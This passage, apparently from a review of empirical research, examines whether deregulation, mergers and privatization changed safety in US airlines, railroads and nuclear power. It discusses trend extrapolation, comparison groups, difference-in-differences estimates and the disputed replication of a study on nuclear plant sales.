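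Mergers caused some of the clearest problems. When Republic Airlines took over Airwest, all of Airwest's DC-9 pilots had to switch to Republic's procedures on a single day. In 1983 a Republic flight lost power and descended from 35,000 to 13,000 feet before the crew restarted the engines. Nance suggests that confusion about fuel pump procedures may have contributed.

After USAir merged with Pacific Southwest and Piedmont in the late 1980s, its rate of *pilot deviations*, actions that might break safety rules, roughly doubled and took about five years to come down. This makes it more plausible that the merger contributed to USAir's poor crash record in 1987–96, although that record could have been bad luck and the deviations do not connect the merger to any particular crash.

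Mergers may harm safety only temporarily. Most of the people interviewed about aviation agreed that mergers were bad for safety in the short term. One argued that they help in the long run, because a large airline can afford its own training center and maintenance staff. If so, a study of the first few years after a merger would measure the disruption of combining two companies and could wrongly attribute it to concentration.

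Downsizing had mixed results. US railroads cut their workforce by about half after deregulation while increasing annual capital spending on track nearly fivefold. Derailments and collisions fell sharply, but federal investigators found that fatigue and inadequate staffing had contributed to several major accidents. Some British nuclear power companies went ahead with planned layoffs even though the expected fall in workload had not happened. The safety regulator worried that plants were losing the knowledge of experienced staff and relying too heavily on contractors. It responded by requiring companies to analyze the safety effects of major staffing changes before making them.

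There is less evidence on contractors. Contract maintenance workers were involved in the events that led to the 1996 ValuJet crash in Florida, but Bier and colleagues found little or no statistical evidence linking contractors to higher accident rates in aviation. One interviewee said contractors at their airline had to meet the same standards as its own staff. Others said safety had suffered in parts of the industry, and blamed low-cost airlines that gave the work to the lowest bidder.

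Case studies like these can show that a problem occurred and how it developed, but not how common it is. The researchers found some harm in every industry, which is unsurprising because the NRC was mainly interested in possible harm. For aviation, they interviewed only five people, chosen for their experience. None had worked for a small airline, where Rose's results suggest that financial pressure does the most damage. Some companies were also reluctant to discuss equipment failures and human error. To estimate how much mergers affect safety, a researcher would need to compare companies that merged with similar companies that did not.

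## Separating market structure from technology and safety regulation

Researchers can study a merger by comparing the merging companies with others, but when a law deregulates a whole industry, they have to compare the industry with its own past. Flying was much more dangerous in the past, mostly for reasons unrelated to competition, such as older aircraft and weaker air traffic control.

Rose's accident model illustrates the size of this problem. In a version with a steady trend instead of separate year effects, the coefficient on time is −0.071, so the accident rate falls by about 7% a year and roughly halves over ten years (e^(−0.71) ≈ 0.49). If a change in the market raised the risk of every flight by 20%, the rate after ten years would be 0.49 × 1.2 ≈ 0.59 of its original level, an apparent improvement of 41%. Even a change that doubled the risk would leave the rate about where it started.

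The 54% fall between the decade before deregulation and the decade after is close to the 51% that the trend alone would produce, but this is weak evidence about deregulation's effect. Rose estimated the trend from data for 1957–86, and the last eight of those years already reflect any effect deregulation had.

Simple averages are even less informative. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, defends deregulation partly by noting that major US airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year on domestic routes in 1955–77 and 21.6 in 1978–90. The midpoints of those periods are 18 years apart, and an accident rate falling by 7% a year would have dropped by 72% in that time without any change in the market.

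### Extending the old trend

The usual remedy is to fit a trend to the years before the change and extend it into the years after. The estimated effect is the gap between the extended trend and the actual record. *Economic deregulation and transport safety* (Elvik, 2006) reviewed 25 studies, most of which assume that past trends would have continued. Elvik considers this perhaps the most reasonable assumption, as long as the fitted trend describes the earlier years well.

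Rose fitted a trend to accidents per departure for 1955–77. Later rates stayed close to the extended trend line, though those for 1987–90 were slightly above it. Rose noted that four years were too few to tell bad luck from a real rise in risk, and that a rise appearing ten years after deregulation might have another cause. In a regression covering 1955–90, neither deregulation nor the time since it had a detectable effect.

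Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, had data up to 1996 and got two answers. Repeating Rose's regression and a similar one by Kanafani and Keeler gave the same result as before, with no detectable change in the trend. Savage then extended a trend fitted to 1960–78. Deaths per passenger-mile stayed near the line until a run of severe crashes in 1994–96. Accidents per departure, however, leveled off after 1978 and ended up far above it. The average annual changes show the slowdown:

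| Decade | Accidents per departure | Fatal accidents per departure |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | −0.4% | −2.2% |
| 1960s | −5.6% | −3.9% |
| 1970s | −8.2% | −7.9% |
| 1980s | −2.1% | +0.6% |
| 1990s, to 1996 | +0.8% | −13.4% |

The choice of baseline probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Rose's trend includes the late 1950s, when accidents per departure were barely falling, which makes the trend flatter and easier for later accident rates to match. The baseline can even determine whether deregulation appears to have raised or lowered the accident rate. Suppose an industry's accident rate halves in the ten years after deregulation. If it had been falling by 8.2% a year, as in the 1970s, the expected rate would be 43% of the original, and deregulation would appear to have raised the rate by 18%. If it had been falling by 5.6% a year, as in the 1960s, the expected rate would be 56% of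 the original, and deregulation would appear to have cut the rate by 11%.

Savage does not blame deregulation for the slowdown. In 1996 the Boeing 727 and the DC-9, both 1960s designs, were still the backbone of the domestic fleet, and air traffic control technology had not changed since 1980. Deregulation would be responsible only if it had delayed better technology, which Savage considers a stretch. Fuel became cheaper after 1980, so airlines would have had less reason to replace older jets with or without deregulation, and the government ran air traffic control. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about aviation history that the accident data cannot confirm.

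One study of this kind, a 1993 doctoral thesis, did estimate a small but statistically significant harmful effect of deregulation. It used accidents and incidents that the NTSB had investigated, kept only those with causes under the airlines' control, and ran a regression on time and a variable for deregulation. Leaving out causes such as the weather should make the test more sensitive. But Oster and Zorn, who also sorted accidents by cause, found that those under the airlines' control fell at least as much as the others. The regression also has the same weakness as Savage's line. If technology stopped improving around 1980, a variable that marks the years after 1978 will pick up the slowdown and make deregulation look harmful.

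Elvik combined the results of ten aviation studies and found no apparent effect on safety. This average is less reassuring than ten separate null findings would normally be, because all ten studies concern the same country and the same law, and many use the same accidents. Combining them can average out differences in method, but it cannot add accidents to the record or correct an assumption that most of the studies share.

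### Year effects and comparison groups

The year effects in Rose's model avoid having to guess the shape of the trend, but they also absorb any change that affects every airline. If deregulation had raised all 35 airlines' accident rates by 20%, each year effect after 1978 would have been ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 higher, and the coefficients on profits, experience and flight length would have stayed the same.

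Researchers can still look at the year effects themselves. Rose did so and saw no rise in risk after deregulation or the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike. But to decide whether the 1983 effect is higher than it would have been without deregulation, researchers must estimate what it would have been, which is the trend problem again.

A comparison group can solve this problem if it shares the improvements in technology but not the change in the market. Savage's 2003 paper reports that after Congress deregulated US trucking in 1980, the fatal crash rate fell faster for large trucks than for all vehicles. Comparing the two rates removes the effects of safer roads, better emergency care and less drunk driving, which benefited everyone. It doesn't remove the effects of the laws Congress passed in 1982, 1984 and 1986, which tightened standards for trucks, created a national license for their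 drivers and paid for more roadside inspections.

A suitable comparison group for US airlines is hard to find. Commuter airlines used the same airspace, but deregulation transformed their business too, and the FAA rewrote their safety rules in the same year. Airlines in Canada and Europe flew many of the same aircraft, but their governments also began to deregulate in the 1980s. The best difference-in-differences comparison in this field comes from nuclear power, where only some plants changed owners.

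### Rail deregulation and privatization

Railways have more accidents than airlines, so changes in their safety are easier to detect, though not necessarily easier to explain. Congress loosened its control of US railroad prices in 1976 and went much further in the Staggers Act of 1980. Collisions and derailments due to track defects, per mile of track, rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978. By the early 2000s, the rate had fallen to a quarter of its 1978 peak.

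The railroads credited the fall in accidents to deregulation, which had given them money for track. Safety regulators told Congress in 1995 that the railroads "simply had the money" to respond to the regulators' own promptings. The timing slightly favors the regulators' explanation, because federal track inspections began to rise steeply after 1978, just as accidents began to fall, whereas track investment rose only from 1982. Savage notes that from then until the mid-1990s, spending and inspections moved together so closely that a statistical model could hardly separate their effects. Both explanations could be true, since an inspector's order to replace a worn rail is more useful if the railroad can afford a new one.

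The railroads also reduced switching, the dangerous work of moving cars between trains, from 30% of train-miles in the mid-1970s to about 11%. Yards and sidings accounted for 70% of collisions and 60% of derailments, so less switching would have reduced accidents even with the same track and inspectors. Ellig and McLaughlin argue in *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* that this too was a benefit of deregulation, because price and service controls had made it largely infeasible to run whole trains for a single customer.

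Ellig and McLaughlin tried to separate economic regulation from safety regulation by measuring both. They used software that counts words such as "must" and "shall" in federal rules and estimates which industries the rules affect. From 1978 to 2013, accidents at the major freight railroads fell from more than 11,000 a year to 1,867, while miles traveled doubled. Ellig and McLaughlin credit the Staggers Act with about 89% of the fall in the accident rate. They conclude that safety rules helped mainly before 1980, when economic regulation was weakening the railroads' own incentive to be careful.

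The direction of this result is plausible, but 89% is far too precise. A word count measures the number of rules and gives the same weight to a rule that inspectors check every week as to one that nobody enforces. It therefore misses inspections, which rose alongside track spending. The comparison also starts in 1978, the worst year for collisions and derailments, so some of the fall may be a recovery from an unusually bad period.

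A study by Clarke and Loeb raises a similar doubt. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans 2013) describes their models of US railroad deaths from 1976 to 1992 in three groups: trespassers, people at level crossings, and employees and passengers. In all three groups, deaths were lower after deregulation than the other variables in the models would imply. Clarke and Loeb suspect that higher profits were the reason. Profits could pay for safer track, which would protect train crews, but it is harder to see how they would protect trespassers, most of whom, according to Savage, are adult men who have been drinking. Closing little-used lines may have reduced trespasser deaths. If that does not explain the result, it suggests that the deregulation variable is picking up the effect of something else that changed at about the same time.

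The main evidence from outside the United States concerns privatization. Britain split British Rail into about 100 organizations and began to privatize them in April 1994. Andrew Evans of Imperial College London, who is not the Evans who studied airline entrants, examined the results in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007). Evans fitted trends to British Rail's accidents per train-kilometer from the late 1960s or early 1970s onward, extended them to about 2003, and compared the actual number of accidents with the number that the trends implied. He later did the same for Japan, which privatized its national railway in 1987. OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which Evans drafted, gives the British figures, and the 2013 survey adds those for Japan:

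| Type of accident | Annual trend before privatization | Actual number after | Expected number | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: fatal accidents to individuals, such as someone struck by a train | −3.6% | 209 | 319 | −110 (26) |
| Britain: fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | −1.5% | 28 | 43.5 | −15.5 (11.4) |
| Britain: fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | −5.0% | 9 | 10.8 | −1.8 (5.0) |
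| Britain: significant train accidents, mostly nonfatal | −4.3% | 915 | 1,146 | −231 (55) |
| Japan: all train accidents | −5.0% | 331 | 452 | −121 (70) |

Every difference is negative, meaning there were fewer accidents than expected. Evans calls the results strong evidence that privatization did not make safety worse, but does not claim that it improved safety. His conclusion is fair for the two British categories with hundreds of accidents, where the difference is more than four times its standard error, but not for fatal train accidents, the category closest to a catastrophe. The 95% confidence interval for fatal train accidents runs from about 12 fewer than expected to 8 more, and 8 more would be an increase of about three-quarters. If privatization had raised the rate of these accidents by half, this comparison would have detected the increase only about one time in five.

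These accidents killed 59 people, compared with an expected 39.6, because a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999. The standard error of this difference is 28.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The writer Christian Wolmar studied the events that led to Ladbroke Grove and to a fatal derailment at Hatfield the next year, and argued that neither would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible but replies that British Rail might have had other accidents instead. Wolmar's evidence helps explain how splitting up a railway can create danger, but it cannot establish the net effect on safety, because nobody can investigate the accidents that the reform may have prevented.

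New technology makes the later years harder to interpret. In 1999 Parliament approved regulations requiring equipment that brakes a train if it approaches a red signal too fast, and by the end of 2003 the railways had installed it. Until the end of the 1990s, trains passing red signals had caused about four fatal accidents a decade. After Ladbroke Grove they caused none up to early 2012, when Evans wrote the survey. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) reports that by the end of 2019 the main lines had gone 12 calendar years without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun. Each additional year of privatized operation provides more data, but it also makes British Rail's old trend a less plausible guide to what would have happened without privatization.

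### Safety rules that changed at the same time

Changes in safety regulation can bias a comparison in either direction. For commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, they bias it in favor of deregulation. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on these airlines' pilot qualifications, crew training and maintenance, and for the first time specified the minimum equipment for their flights. Their death rate per passenger boarding fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85.

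Rose attributes much of this improvement to the new rules, while Savage gives more credit to the aircraft. Piston engines powered about three-quarters of the commuter fleet in 1978 but only about a quarter in 1994, by which time most of the aircraft were turboprops. Deregulation helped bring about this change by sending more passengers to commuter airlines, which then needed larger aircraft. The new rules, better aircraft and a freer market all came in over the same period.

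For the large airlines, reduced safety inspection probably made the effects of deregulation look worse. The number of large jet carriers grew from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the FAA kept cutting its staff until 1984, and the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The FAA admitted that certifying new airlines had left it with little time for routine inspections. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that new airlines had good accident records because inspectors watched them closely. The FAA examined new airlines before they could fly, but it seems to have paid much less attention to airlines already in operation.

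A before-and-after comparison would also count any accidents caused by the air traffic controllers' strike against deregulation. The government fired more than 11,000 striking controllers in 1981, and in 1987 there were still fewer controllers than before the strike, although scheduled departures had grown by 44% since 1978. The strike probably caused few accidents, because air traffic control was a primary factor in less than 5% of major jet carriers' accidents in 1970–86. Even if the strike had doubled the number of such accidents, the total would have risen by less than 5%.

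Adjusting for these changes is not always right, because some of them were reactions to deregulation. Suppose that competition raises truck crashes by 20%, and Congress responds with safety laws that cut them by 25%. Crashes end up 10% lower, since 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. A researcher who adjusts for the laws will report that competition raised crashes by 20%, while one who does not will report that crashes fell by 10% after deregulation. Both are correct, but the first figure is the effect of competition with the safety rules held fixed, and the second is the effect of deregulating in a country whose legislature responds to danger. The second would be a poor guide for a government that planned to leave its safety rules unchanged.

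### Competition under a safety regulator

Safety regulation also limits how far the findings apply, even if it does not change. As McKenzie puts it, "safety was never deregulated." Suppose the rules require an airline to spend $100 per flight on safety, and it would otherwise choose to spend $80. If new competition lowers the amount it would choose to $60, the airline still has to spend $100, so its accident rate doesn't change. Without the rules, the same competition would have cut its safety spending by a quarter. A study of this airline would correctly find that competition had no effect, but it would be dangerous to apply that finding to an industry without such rules.

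Real rules are less rigid than this. Rose notes that compliance depends on what it costs, how likely inspectors are to detect a violation and how large the penalty is. If inspectors rarely check for violations, a rule may do little to stop an airline under financial pressure from cutting its spending.

The years from 1978 to 1984 are an interesting test because the FAA's rules stayed in force, but its inspectors were badly overstretched just when new competition was putting the most pressure on weak airlines. Savage finds nothing unusual in the accident data for those years. Airlines may have had enough reasons of their own to be careful, or struggling airlines may have been able to rely for a while on past investments, such as experienced pilots and well-maintained aircraft, before cuts in training and maintenance led to accidents. Savage also thinks the country may have been lucky, and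 doubts that anyone will ever know how close it came to having more accidents. The record suggests that a few years of inadequate inspection were not disastrous, but it provides almost no information about what would happen after decades without inspection.

Other governments usually kept or strengthened their safety rules when they reformed their transport industries. The OECD found no evidence that railway restructuring had harmed safety in the countries with usable data, but also found that governments had generally put substantially more resources into safety regulation. There are also few studies. Egan and colleagues searched for research on the health and safety effects of privatization in developed countries since 1945. From more than 13,000 titles, they found 11 usable studies, and the only one about railways was an early version of Evans's.

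To learn how much the results depend on regulation, researchers would need to compare similar changes in competition under strong and weak safety regulators. Ellig and McLaughlin found that safety rules seemed to matter most when the railroads had weak reasons of their own to prevent accidents, so competition and regulation may interact. If so, regulators would matter more in a market that weakens companies' own reasons to prevent accidents.

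### Passengers who changed carriers

The accident rate of the large jet airlines also leaves out some of deregulation's effects, because it covers only the people who flew on them. After 1978, many jet airlines stopped serving small towns, and commuter airlines took over. In 1979–85, 1.27 passengers died per million boardings on commuter airlines, compared with 0.38 on the largest established airlines, so the switch appears to have more than tripled the risk per boarding.

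Oster and Zorn showed that the true difference was smaller. The commuter airlines that replaced jets were usually the larger ones, and the 20 largest had a rate of 0.67 deaths per million boardings. Their flights also made fewer stops, and each stop adds a takeoff and a landing. On the 60 routes that Oster and Zorn studied, the average number of stops fell from 0.59 to 0.30 per trip. The risk per million trips was therefore

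- 0.38 × 1.59 ≈ 0.60 on the jets
- 0.67 × 1.30 ≈ 0.87 on the commuter airlines.

This is an increase of about 45%. Savage estimates that the switch to commuter airlines cost five to eight lives a year.

Savage adds about one death a year for the new jet airlines and two or three for financial pressure, to reach a total of 9 to 12 extra deaths a year from deregulation. The figure for financial pressure is the weakest part of this estimate. Savage applied Rose's average link between profits and accidents to all departures by airlines recently in bankruptcy, although Rose had found no clear link for the largest airlines.

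Many more people may have lived because they flew instead of driving. Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, estimated that deregulation cut fares by 8.6% and increased flights by 6.7%. They used a model of the demand for car travel to estimate that people drove 2.2% fewer miles between cities as a result. After allowing for typical airline passengers being safer drivers than average, they concluded that the reduction in driving prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year.

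Other estimates of the same effect vary widely. McKenzie and a colleague, John Warner, had earlier put it at about 1,700 deaths a year. Rose shows that this is implausible because it implies that 43 billion miles of car travel shifted to flying each year. With two people in each car, that is 86 billion passenger-miles, which would account for most of the growth in air travel between 1975 and 1985. Using the FAA's assumption that only 5% of additional air travel replaces driving, McKenzie got 27 deaths a year.

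These estimates have the same trend problem as the accident studies. Bylow and Savage used 24 years of data to estimate the effect of deregulation on fares, with a linear trend and a variable for the years from 1978 onward. Their estimate would therefore include the effect of anything else that made flying cheaper after 1978 and that their other variables did not capture. Their estimate for the number of flights was not statistically significant. Still, the number of lives saved was probably larger than Savage's 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air, since even the lowest estimate of lives saved is more than twice as high.

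Such shifts can also increase deaths. Congress deregulated trucking and railroads at about the same time, and some freight moved from rail to road, which is more dangerous. According to a study by Kenneth Boyer, this caused at least 30 extra deaths a year, and perhaps as many as 230.

A government deciding whether to deregulate airlines should count all the road deaths avoided when people fly instead of driving. But these avoided deaths are not evidence that competition makes companies careful, because a family that flies instead of driving is safer even if the airline has become slightly more careless.

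### US airline mergers after 2005

The most recent large change in the US airline market was toward concentration. US Airways merged with America West in 2005, Delta with Northwest in 2008, United with Continental in 2010, Southwest with AirTran in 2011 and American with US Airways in 2013. By then, four airlines carried most domestic passengers.

Flying also became much safer. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports that US passenger and cargo airlines had 71 fatal accidents in 1983–2000 and 23 in 2001–17. The fatal accident rate per flight hour fell by 80%. Between a crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009 and the Washington collision in January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one passenger.

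The 80% fall is close to what the old trend would produce, so it doesn't show that concentration made flying safer. The midpoints of the two periods are 17.5 years apart, and if the accident rate kept falling by Rose's 7% a year, it would drop by 71% in that time. With only 23 fatal accidents in the later period, chance could easily explain the difference between 71% and 80%. The trend may not apply so many years later, especially since it covers all accidents and not just fatal ones. But crediting the mergers with the fall would require explaining why safety would otherwise have stopped improving.

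Safety practices were also changing. In 2007 the FAA began a program in which airlines pool data from flight recorders and voluntary reports by their crews, so one airline can learn from another's near-misses. After the Buffalo crash, Congress and the FAA required more flying experience for new airline pilots and set stricter limits on crews' working hours. These measures are at least as plausible an explanation as the mergers, but the accident record does not establish their effect either. All the large airlines took part in the data-sharing program while the industry was consolidating, so no group of large airlines experienced one change without the other.

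The two explanations may overlap. Four large airlines might agree to share data more easily than a dozen small ones, in which case concentration would account for part of the program's benefits. But the airlines might have shared data just as readily without merging. Comparing airlines that merged at different times could help in principle, but many of the 23 fatal accidents happened before most of the mergers, and too few happened afterward to detect anything but a very large effect.

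## Sales of US nuclear plants and the dispute over their effect on safety

Between 1999 and 2007, US utilities transferred 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers and kept the other 55. Researchers can use those 55 as a comparison group, which they lacked for the airlines.

### Which reactors changed hands

Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, studied how the sales affected electricity output. At the end of 1998, utilities still owned every US reactor. Utilities could pass most of the cost of an outage on to their customers, while the independent producers' shareholders bore it themselves. Picker's (2011) summary of the study, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, reports that each extra hour of operation earned a typical plant about $120,000 in profit.

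Some utilities already had reason to avoid breakdowns. By the end of 1990, 60 reactors in 16 states were under some kind of incentive scheme. In California, for example, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant received a fixed rate for every kilowatt-hour from 1988 onward, and the plant's output rose substantially. Comparing sold and unsold reactors therefore measures the effect of a stronger incentive to keep running, since some of the unsold reactors already had a weaker one.

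The first sale came in July 1999, when Boston Edison sold the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts to Entergy. By November 2002, 36 reactors had changed owners, and Hausman puts the median sale in 2001. Some of these transactions were not ordinary sales. In January 2001, 14 reactors in Illinois and Pennsylvania passed from two utilities to Exelon, a company formed by merging the utilities' businesses. The main change for these reactors was how they earned money.

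The Exelon transfer also makes the evidence less precise than the number of reactors suggests. Davis and Wolfram's standard errors allow for correlated outcomes among reactors at the same plant but treat different plants as independent. If Exelon had introduced a new maintenance program in 2001 for reasons unrelated to electricity prices, the program could have changed the records of seven plants at once.

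State politics largely determined which reactors were in which group. In every state except Michigan, utilities sold either all of their reactors or none, and the best predictors of deregulation were liberal politics and high electricity prices. Buyers therefore had little chance to pick out reactors that were about to improve. The two groups were alike in some ways and very different in others:

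| | Sold (48 reactors) | Not sold (55 reactors) |
|---|---|---|
| Average capacity, megawatts | 922 | 960 |
| Average age at the end of 1998, years | 18.8 | 18.4 |
| Other reactors run by the same company, 1998 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Boiling water design | 46% | 22% |
| In the Northeast | 50% | 0% |
| In the South | 13% | 67% |

### Difference-in-differences

A *difference-in-differences* study subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. Davis and Wolfram's version is a regression with one observation for each reactor in each month from 1970 to 2009:

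*Y*ᵢₜ = β × Soldᵢₜ + γ*X*ᵢₜ + δᵢ + ωₜ + εᵢₜ

*Y*ᵢₜ is the outcome for reactor *i* in month *t*, such as its output as a percentage of its design capacity. Soldᵢₜ is 1 from the month of the sale onward and 0 before it, and is always 0 for a reactor that was never sold. The reactor effect δᵢ and the month effect ωₜ correspond to the carrier and year effects in Rose's airline model. *X*ᵢₜ is the reactor's age, and εᵢₜ is everything else that affects the outcome. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of a sale.

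This interpretation of β depends on the *parallel-trends assumption*. If *Y*⁰ is the outcome a reactor would have had without any sale, then

E(*Y*⁰ after − *Y*⁰ before | sold) = E(*Y*⁰ after − *Y*⁰ before | not sold)

Nobody can observe the left side of this equation, because it describes what would have happened to the sold reactors had they not been sold. Researchers can check only whether the groups followed the same trend before the sales, as the comparison requires. The groups may start at different levels, because the reactor effects account for that.

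The result can also depend on whether "the same change" means the same number of events or the same percentage. Suppose emergency shutdowns per reactor per year fall from 1.2 to 0.6 at sold reactors and from 0.8 to 0.36 at unsold ones. The rate fell by 0.6 at the sold reactors and by 0.44 at the others, so the sales seem to have prevented 0.16 shutdowns per reactor per year. But the rate fell by 50% at the sold reactors and by 55% at the others, so the sales seem to have raised it by 11% (0.50/0.45 ≈ 1.11). This choice is important because emergency shutdowns fell substantially at both groups of US reactors between 1999 and 2009.

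Long outages in the late 1990s are the main threat to the parallel-trends assumption. Between 1996 and 1998, ten reactors were out of service for a year or more, and utilities later sold seven of them. If repairs during those outages permanently improved the reactors, those reactors would have run better in the 2000s under any owner, and the regression would overstate the effect of the sales.

### Output and larger fleets

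For output, Davis and Wolfram tested this and several other threats:

| Version of the analysis | Effect of a sale on output, percentage points of capacity (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10.2 (2.0) |
| Without reactors in the Northeast | 11.0 (2.7) |
| Without the years 1996–98 | 8.8 (2.0) |
| Without the ten reactors that had year-long outages | 8.2 (1.9) |
| With separate terms for the long outages and the three years after each | 7.4 (1.5) |
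| With every sale dated January 2001 | 7.9 (2.4) |

The long outages account for part of the gain but clearly not all of it. The last version of the analysis gives every sale the same date. When sales happen at different times, the regression partly uses reactors sold early as a comparison for reactors sold later, which distorts the estimate if the effect grows with time. Using a single date avoids this problem but gets many of the dates wrong. The estimated effect is still more than three times its standard error. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, repeated the analysis with additional years of data, and the effect remained.

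Most of the extra output came from reactors being out of service less often. A sold reactor ran for about two more weeks a year, but while running it produced no more than an unsold one, apart from modest increases in its licensed capacity. This fits the theory that shutdowns cost a competitive plant more.

The sales also put reactors into larger fleets. In the mid-1990s the average reactor's operator ran fewer than three others. By 2009 it ran more than six, and three companies controlled over a third of US nuclear capacity. A large fleet might improve reliability even without competition. A utility with a single reactor may hire contractors to refuel it every 18 months, while a company with 15 can employ permanent specialists and pass lessons from one plant to the next.

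Davis and Wolfram tried to separate the effect of a sale from the effect of fleet size. The comparison relied on companies that had merged without selling reactors into the market and on a few, such as Entergy, that owned both sold and unsold reactors. With both variables in the regression, a sale raised output by 7.8 percentage points (standard error 2.3), and each additional reactor in the fleet raised it by 0.48 points (0.28). Moving from three other reactors to six would therefore add about 1.4 points. Among reactors that utilities never sold, the fleet effect was larger, at 0.87 points per reactor (0.34). Davis and Wolfram reasonably conclude that the sales account for most of the gain, but the estimate of the fleet effect is too imprecise to show how much of the rest it explains.

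They did not attempt the same separation for emergency shutdowns. If larger fleets rather than market prices explained any improvement in safety, the US sales would be evidence in favor of concentration.

The benefits may also have depended on conditions in the United States. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) extended the analysis of reliability to reactors in 38 countries. Freer electricity markets brought large gains in the United States and Canada but modest gains or none elsewhere, even in countries that had opened their markets earlier and more completely. This may be because the US reactors that utilities later sold had been running somewhat less than the others during the 1980s and 1990s, so they had more room to improve.

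### Four measures of safety

More output could have come at the expense of safety, for instance if the new owners had rushed repairs to restart their reactors. Hausman tested this with a difference-in-differences design and four outcomes:

- *Initiating events*, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction. In practice these are mainly emergency shutdowns.
- Fires.
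- Escalated enforcement actions, which the NRC takes against more serious violations of its rules.
- The amount of radiation that workers receive.

All four fell at the sold plants relative to the unsold ones. Hausman describes the estimates as noisy, because unsafe events are rare, but reports that they held up in several specifications. The first version, from 2011, concluded that safety had not deteriorated and had in some cases improved. The abstract published in 2014 makes the stronger claim that safety improved.

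The four outcomes are not independent tests, since one equipment failure can cause both a shutdown and a violation. Radiation exposure is a weaker sign of accident risk because workers receive much of their dose during refueling and repairs. A shorter outage can reduce their exposure without making a meltdown less likely.

Davis and Wolfram's estimate for emergency shutdowns shows how uncertain such results are. Their data included 831 shutdowns from 1999 to 2009, or 0.73 per reactor per year. They estimated that sales lowered the rate by about 30%, but the p-value was 0.09, so the estimate was not significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 65% to a rise of about 5%. This is fairly good evidence against a large increase in shutdowns, but much weaker evidence that shutdowns fell. A simple graph of shutdowns at sold and unsold reactors over the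 same years shows little sign that the two groups diverged.

The improvement per hour of operation is slightly larger, because the sold reactors ran more. If a reactor runs 4% more hours and has 30% fewer shutdowns, its hourly shutdown rate falls by about 33% (0.70/1.04 ≈ 0.67). The hourly rate better measures how carefully the owner runs the plant, while the yearly rate matters more to people who live nearby.

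Why are 831 events not enough for a clear answer? The study has to estimate four rates, and each adds its own random variation. If the sold reactors have *a* events before the sales and *b* after, and the others have *c* and *d*, the estimated effect is the ratio (*b*/*a*)/(*d*/*c*). Under the Poisson model, the logarithm of this ratio has a standard error of

√(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

Suppose each group has 100 events before the sales and would have 300 afterward if the sales had no effect. An estimated fall in events would have to be at least about 28% to be statistically significant, and the true fall would have to be about 38% for the study to have 80% power. If the true fall were 20%, the study would detect it only 27% of the time, and would overstate its size whenever it did.

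Using a comparison group therefore makes a study less precise as well as less biased. If events are equally common in all four cells, the standard error is twice as large as in a before-and-after comparison with the same total number of events, so detecting a given effect takes four times as many events. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 3,800 events instead of 950. At the 1999–2009 rate, US reactors would take about 50 years to have that many emergency shutdowns.

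### The replication and the reply

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) replicated Hausman's study, concentrating on initiating events. They identified several problems with the methods and data in this line of research. After they corrected these, the effect of the sales was much smaller and less significant. It was consistently insignificant when they used only the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009.

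The corrections are the more serious criticism because they change the estimate even when all the years are included, whereas leaving out two years can make a result insignificant without changing the estimate much. In the invented example, suppose there are nine years after the sales. The sold reactors have 22% fewer events than they would have had without the sales in seven of those years, and 50% fewer in the other two. Over all nine years the fall is about 28%, which is just significant (p ≈ 0.048). Without the two unusual years it is 22%, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.15). Only the first result would support a headline that sales made reactors safer, although the two estimates differ by only six percentage points.

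Influential years are also easy to find, since nine years contain 36 possible pairs and some pair will always contribute the most to the result. But the dates could matter, because new maintenance practices might take several years to prevent shutdowns, and the benefits might have appeared only in the late 2000s. If so, stopping the analysis at 2007 would be an unfair test of Hausman's theory. Lei and Tsai's other test presumably keeps some years after 2009, since it would be identical to the first if their data ended then. A growing benefit should have shown up in those later years too, but the effect was still insignificant, which makes it more plausible that 2008 and 2009 were unusually lucky.

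Hausman answered the criticisms in the same issue of the journal, in *Comment* (2019). The replication's result concerns initiating events and does not affect the original study's findings on fires, enforcement actions and radiation exposure, which all moved in the same direction. An insignificant fall in initiating events also does not suggest that they rose. After the replication, the conclusion of Hausman's 2011 version, that safety did not deteriorate, is better supported than the stronger claim that it improved.

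Competent researchers can reach different answers here partly because they must make many decisions before running a regression. Davis and Wolfram had to settle disagreements among their sources about when some sales took place, decide whether a joint venture counted as part of Exelon's fleet, and exclude a reactor in Alabama that had been closed for two decades. Giving every sale the same date reduced their estimate for output by almost a quarter. A reduction of that size would make a barely significant effect insignificant, though an effect five times its standard error would still be clearly significant.

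A few plants can determine a study's result even when the events it measures are common, as coal purchases are. In another study of electricity deregulation, Cicala (2015) found that deregulated coal plants paid much less for their fuel. Han, Houde and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, reanalyzed the data with methods that are less sensitive to extreme observations. The effect shrank to less than half its original size and was no longer statistically significant. The extreme observations included the plants of a single company, which had renegotiated its coal contracts before anyone began to discuss deregulation.

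### Shutdowns that begin on the grid

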